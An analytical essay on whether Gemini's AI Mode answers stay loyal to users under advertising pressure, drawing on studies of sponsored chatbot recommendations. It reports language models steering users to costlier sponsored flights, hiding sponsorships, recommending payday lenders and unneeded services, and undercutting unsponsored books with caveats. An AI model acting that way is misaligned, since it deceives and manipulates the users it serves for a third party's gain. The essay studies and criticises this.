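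People delegate more to AI Mode than to ordinary search, where they open a few links and compare the products themselves. When Gemini recommends three jackets with a reason for each, it has already done most of the comparing. Between 30% and 45% of US consumers use generative AI to research and compare products, according to figures that Salvi and colleagues cite. But few people hand over the whole decision. They can open Gemini's sources or look elsewhere, and they are more likely to do so for a television than for a phone case. The argument that paid influence would make the assistant disloyal is therefore stronger for purchases like phone cases, which people check less.

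Brin and Page wrote that even experts find search engines very difficult to evaluate. AI Mode lists sources, which help a reader check what Gemini included but not what it left out or played down. This matters because in Salvi and colleagues' bookshop experiment, the chatbots praised sponsored books lavishly, but the tactics most strongly associated with people choosing a sponsored book weakened the alternatives. The chatbots added caveats to the other books or described them flatly, and they wrote on average 67 more words about a sponsored book than about an unsponsored one. Only 22.3% of the people who used the openly persuasive chatbot without a label noticed any bias, although those who did were usually right about which books it favoured.

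Advertisers and users often want the same thing. If a pool owner needs a vacuum and a shop sells a good one, both can gain from an ad. Their interests conflict when a rival's product is better, when something cheaper would do, or when the person doesn't need to buy anything. The argument requires only that such conflicts sometimes happen, which is hard to deny.

The conclusion also matches how lawyers would treat a human agent. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) considers a shopping agent whose operator has secretly told it to favour certain sellers, even when others charge less. It concludes that such an agent would be working for its operator "and not entirely for the user".

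### When the best advice is to buy nothing

Suppose a cyclist tells AI Mode that their three-year-old rain jacket has started to soak through and asks which new one to buy, and the jacket maker Oldmere is bidding on the search. The cyclist's jacket has no holes. Its water-repellent finish is probably just dirty, and washing the jacket and drying it on low heat will often restore it. The best advice is to try that before buying a new one.

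If Gemini is loyal, it tells the cyclist to wash the jacket and explains why. Google can still put a row of Oldmere jackets underneath, marked "Sponsored". Oldmere wants the cyclist to ignore Gemini's advice, and the ad may succeed, because a new jacket is nicer than an old one. But the cyclist has honest advice, can see that Oldmere paid for the row, and can choose between washing the old jacket and buying a new one.

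Suppose Google shows no ads, but Oldmere's bid leads Gemini to recommend three new jackets, with Oldmere's first, and not to mention washing. Every sentence about the jackets may be accurate. The cyclist spends $180 and believes the advice was good. In a subtler version, Gemini mentions washing but adds that results vary and that many cyclists prefer to replace an older jacket. The chatbots in the bookshop used such caveats against unsponsored books.

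The disloyal page has fewer visible ads than the loyal one, so counting ads is a poor way to judge loyalty. An ad blocker could remove the sponsored row from the loyal page, but it couldn't restore the advice about washing that is missing from the disloyal one.

The ads that Gemini helps to write are a harder case. Advertisers can't write, edit or approve the AI explainers in these ads, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google Says Lower AI Mode Monetization Weighed On Search Growth*. Gemini generates them from the user's question, its own answer and public sources, including the advertiser's website. Below the advice to wash the jacket, an explainer might describe Oldmere's model as ideal for riders whose old jacket lets in water. The answer would still be loyal, and the label would still identify the explainer as part of an ad. But Gemini would have advised the cyclist and then argued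 for the advertiser, and a lawyer generally may not act for both sides in the same dispute.

### What models do when a company names its sponsors

In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested what language models do when a company asks them to favour paying businesses. They gave 23 models, including several versions of Gemini, the job of a flight-booking assistant. The models' standing instructions encouraged but did not require them to favour a few randomly chosen airlines that paid the booking company a commission. Each model then had to recommend one of two flights, and the sponsored one cost nearly twice as much.

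Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the more expensive flight more than half the time. In another test, the user asked to book with an airline that wasn't a sponsor. When models brought up a sponsored flight anyway, they failed to mention the sponsorship 65% of the time on average. The table gives results for five of the newer models. The ranges cover richer and poorer users and, where tested, different levels of reasoning.

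| Model | Recommended the dearer, sponsored flight | Didn't disclose the sponsorship when raising a sponsored flight |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 83% | 35–38% |
| Qwen 3 Next | 70% | 61–76% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50% | 81–99% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37% | 65–74% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 28% | 95–100% |

The models didn't state false facts about either flight, so an accuracy check would have missed the problem. Claude seldom pushed the sponsor but was among the worst models at disclosing the sponsorship. Many models also treated users differently based on how rich they seemed. On average, they recommended the sponsored flight to 64.1% of users who appeared well off and 48.6% of those who didn't. Even when a user could afford only the cheaper ticket, models recommended the more expensive one 21.4% of the time.

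Wu and colleagues also varied the commission and the user's wealth, to see which of them affected the recommendation. They modelled the probability of recommending the sponsored flight as

P(sponsored) = *σ*(*α* + *β*(*c*ₙ − *c*ₛ)/*w* + *γrc*ₛ).

Here *c*ₛ is the price of the sponsored flight, *c*ₙ the price of the other flight, *w* the user's wealth and *r* the commission rate. The function *σ* converts any number into a probability. The model's general tendency to favour sponsors is *α*, while *β* measures how much it responds to the cost to the user and *γ* how much it responds to the company's commission. Because the sponsored flight costs more, a positive *β* makes the model less likely to recommend it, especially to someone with little money. A loyal assistant would have a *γ* of zero and would not favour a flight merely because its airline was a sponsor.

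Most models leaned towards the sponsor, though they also took the user's costs into account. Naming the sponsors was often enough to tilt a model's advice, but the size of the commission had a less consistent effect. Gemini 3 Pro came fairly close to the loyal pattern on this test, with a *γ* of only 0.01 and a stronger response to the user's costs than any other model that reasoned before answering.

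Two other tests resemble the rain jacket case. In both, the instructions encouraged the model to promote a service, but only when this was necessary for the user's benefit. In the first test, a user asked for help with a maths problem. Every model solved it every time, so the user didn't need a paid study service, but many models recommended one anyway. In the second, a user in serious financial trouble asked for advice, and the sponsors were payday lenders, which charge very high interest on short-term loans. Claude 4.5 Opus almost never recommended one, while all the other models in that test did so more than 60% of the time.

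These results depend partly on the model. When *Just Ask for a Table* repeated the flight test on ten freely downloadable models, they recommended the sponsored flight between 17% and 81% of the time, averaging 46.9%. GPT-4o's rate was 45%, well below the 71% or so implied by the original experiment, possibly because OpenAI had updated it in between. When the user first asked for a neutral comparison table, the average for the ten models fell to 1.0%. But users have to suspect a problem before they ask for a table, and then have to do much of the comparing they had hoped to leave to the assistant. Comparing prices also does little to protect someone who shouldn't take out a payday loan at any price.

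Wu and colleagues found that most models favoured sponsors less when told to act only for the customer. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini favoured them more, and often recommended the more expensive flight over 90% of the time. A company that wanted a loyal assistant would therefore have to test it, because instructing it to be loyal might not be enough.

In the bookshop experiment, a persuasive chatbot led nearly three times as many people to choose a sponsored book as a search engine did. Salvi and colleagues found no significant differences between their five models, whereas Wu and colleagues found very large differences between theirs. The instructions probably explain much of this, since Wu and colleagues left the models some discretion while Salvi and colleagues told theirs outright to sell. A model's restraint may therefore not protect users from a company determined to override it.

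The persuaded participants did not seem to value their books less. When the researchers offered a dollar in exchange for the book, between 30.3% and 38.7% of each group kept it, with no significant difference between groups. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) also notes this limit on the evidence of harm. But one book from a list of popular titles may suit a reader about as well as another, so the experiment couldn't show the harm of buying an unnecessary jacket or a flight at twice the price.

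These experiments show what models can do when asked to favour a sponsor. They aren't evidence that Google asks Gemini to do this in Search.

### Do people accept this when they use a free service?

An agent who wants to serve a third party needs the principal's consent to that particular conflict of interest. People who know that ads pay for Google Search have arguably accepted seeing ads, but they haven't thereby consented to worse advice. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* gives the example of a platform funded by payday lenders. If a user asked it about small-business loans, a loyal platform would have to disclose that funding, remove the conflict or decline to advise.

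The reply would be much stronger if Google presented Gemini as a salesperson. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) discusses an example from OpenAI's guidelines, in which a shop's AI agent won't sell a competitor's product but offers to describe the shop's own. Customers who know they are talking to the shop's agent are unlikely to mistake it for their own. Google could likewise avoid the charge of disloyalty by announcing that advertisers get preference in AI Mode's answers. It has told people the opposite, presumably because they value AI Mode as an adviser.

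Another reply is that relevant ads are useful. Google said in 2025 that people found ads in AI Overviews helpful because they could quickly connect with relevant businesses. In October 2026 it said its research showed that people were comfortable with ads in AI Mode. It cited similar click rates for sponsored and organic products, based on two weeks of its own US data.

Even if Google is right about this, it has shown only that labelled ads can help. If Oldmere's jacket is the best choice for the cyclist, a good independent answer should recommend it without payment. Payment changes the recommendation only when Gemini would otherwise have written something else. That change could improve the answer if Gemini has overlooked a good product from a new company that few websites have mentioned, since the company's willingness to pay may be a sign that the product suits the question. But a labelled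 ad can bring that product to the cyclist's attention without altering the advice.

The reply about free access is more serious. ChatGPT has more than 900 million weekly users and just over 50 million paying subscribers, according to *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses*, so about one user in eighteen pays. If advertising lets the rest use a much better assistant than they could otherwise afford, it does a lot of good. *Monetizing Intelligence* (2026) models this choice mathematically and finds that adding an ad-supported plan to a subscription-only service can make some of that plan's users better off. In the same model, users on ad-free plans and plans with fewer ads are worse off.

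Widening access is a good argument for ads but a weaker one for altered answers, since labelled ads have paid for free search for decades. Wu and colleagues add that anyone who defends ads on these grounds should account for how much less useful the assistant becomes. Still, a free assistant whose advice is slightly slanted could be better for many people than no assistant. Some might accept that bargain, but they can only choose it if they are told about the slant.

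### How much more Google could earn

The argument about free access would be stronger if labelled ads couldn't pay for AI answers. Alphabet's search revenue was $63.35 billion in the third quarter of 2026, almost the same as the previous quarter's $63.27 billion, even though searches were growing at their fastest rate in five years. Google's Philipp Schindler partly blamed the slowdown in revenue growth on "the lower monetization we were seeing" in AI Mode, as Business Today reported.

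Search Engine Journal noted that Schindler didn't say what AI Mode's earnings were lower than, or by how much, though TechCentral.ie's *Google looks for ways to recoup billions invested in AI* reasonably assumes he meant traditional searches. Google's difficulty seems specific to AI Mode, because in May 2025 the company said that searches with an AI Overview earned money at the same rate as the same searches without one.

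Schindler called currency movements the largest cause of the slowdown, and also mentioned weaker spending by some Asian retailers and the end of the football World Cup. If search revenue had kept growing at 17% a year instead of slowing to 12%, it would have been about $2.8 billion higher that quarter. AI Mode accounts for an undisclosed part of that difference.

Search Engine Journal's *Google Search Queries Hit A 5-Year High, And Search Revenue Didn’t Follow* argues that AI Mode is the only one of these causes that will last. Exchange rates can reverse, but Google is encouraging people to use AI Mode, where each additional search earns less. The columnist discloses running a company that measures businesses' visibility in AI answers. The reasoning holds unless Google can earn more from AI Mode.

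Google's stated remedy is to show ads to more users on more queries. Two weeks after the results, an analyst counted four ad placements around one AI Mode response, according to *Google AI Mode gains local retailer ads* (Rijo, 2026). Rijo cautions that at least one of those formats had already appeared in March, so the screenshots don't prove that Google was reacting to its results.

Adding labelled ads is a loyal way to earn more if the answers stay independent. But Google can fit only so many ads around an answer before they annoy people, and it has little to sell to a cyclist who has decided to wash an old jacket. Altering the answer would take up no space, and few users would notice. Brin and Page wrote in 1998 that the better a search engine is, the fewer ads people need to find what they want.

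Google also has a strong reason to protect its answers, since people who stopped trusting AI Mode could switch to another assistant. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told analysts that the user experience comes first, "followed by monetization". Even honest ads can reduce trust somewhat. *Monetizing Intelligence* cites an experiment in which disclosing an ad for a product that people had asked about made the AI seem less neutral. This could persuade a company to keep ads well away from its answers, or tempt it to make the disclosure less noticeable.

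### What other AI companies have promised

Other companies have dealt with this conflict differently. Qiu and Mei collected their official positions as of May 2026.

| Company | Ads | What it says about its answers |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Labelled ads below ChatGPT's responses for eligible users of the Free and Go plans | Ads don't influence them |
| Anthropic | None in or beside conversations with Claude | Advertisers don't influence them, and Claude includes no product placements that the user didn't ask for |
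| Perplexity | No paid places among related products, though US users can buy products through the service | An algorithm ranks the product listings, and advertisers can't pay to appear among related products |

OpenAI's promise is the closest to Google's, and outsiders find it just as hard to check. But OpenAI also gives users ways to avoid ads. When it launched ads in February 2026, people could upgrade to a more expensive plan or stay on the free one with fewer messages a day. Google shows ads in AI Overviews to all users by default.

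Anthropic's position removes the conflict with advertisers if the company keeps to it. But a company that sells subscriptions still gains when people come to depend on its assistant, and the duty proposed in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* covers engagement as well as advertising. Perplexity's promise about payment is narrower, since it concerns product listings. If Perplexity earns anything from purchases made through it, it has a reason to prefer that the cyclist buy a new jacket, of any brand, rather than wash the old one.

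Companies can also change their minds. Salvi and colleagues note that the industry had described advertising in chatbots as "uniquely unsettling" and a "last resort" before major companies began experimenting with it.
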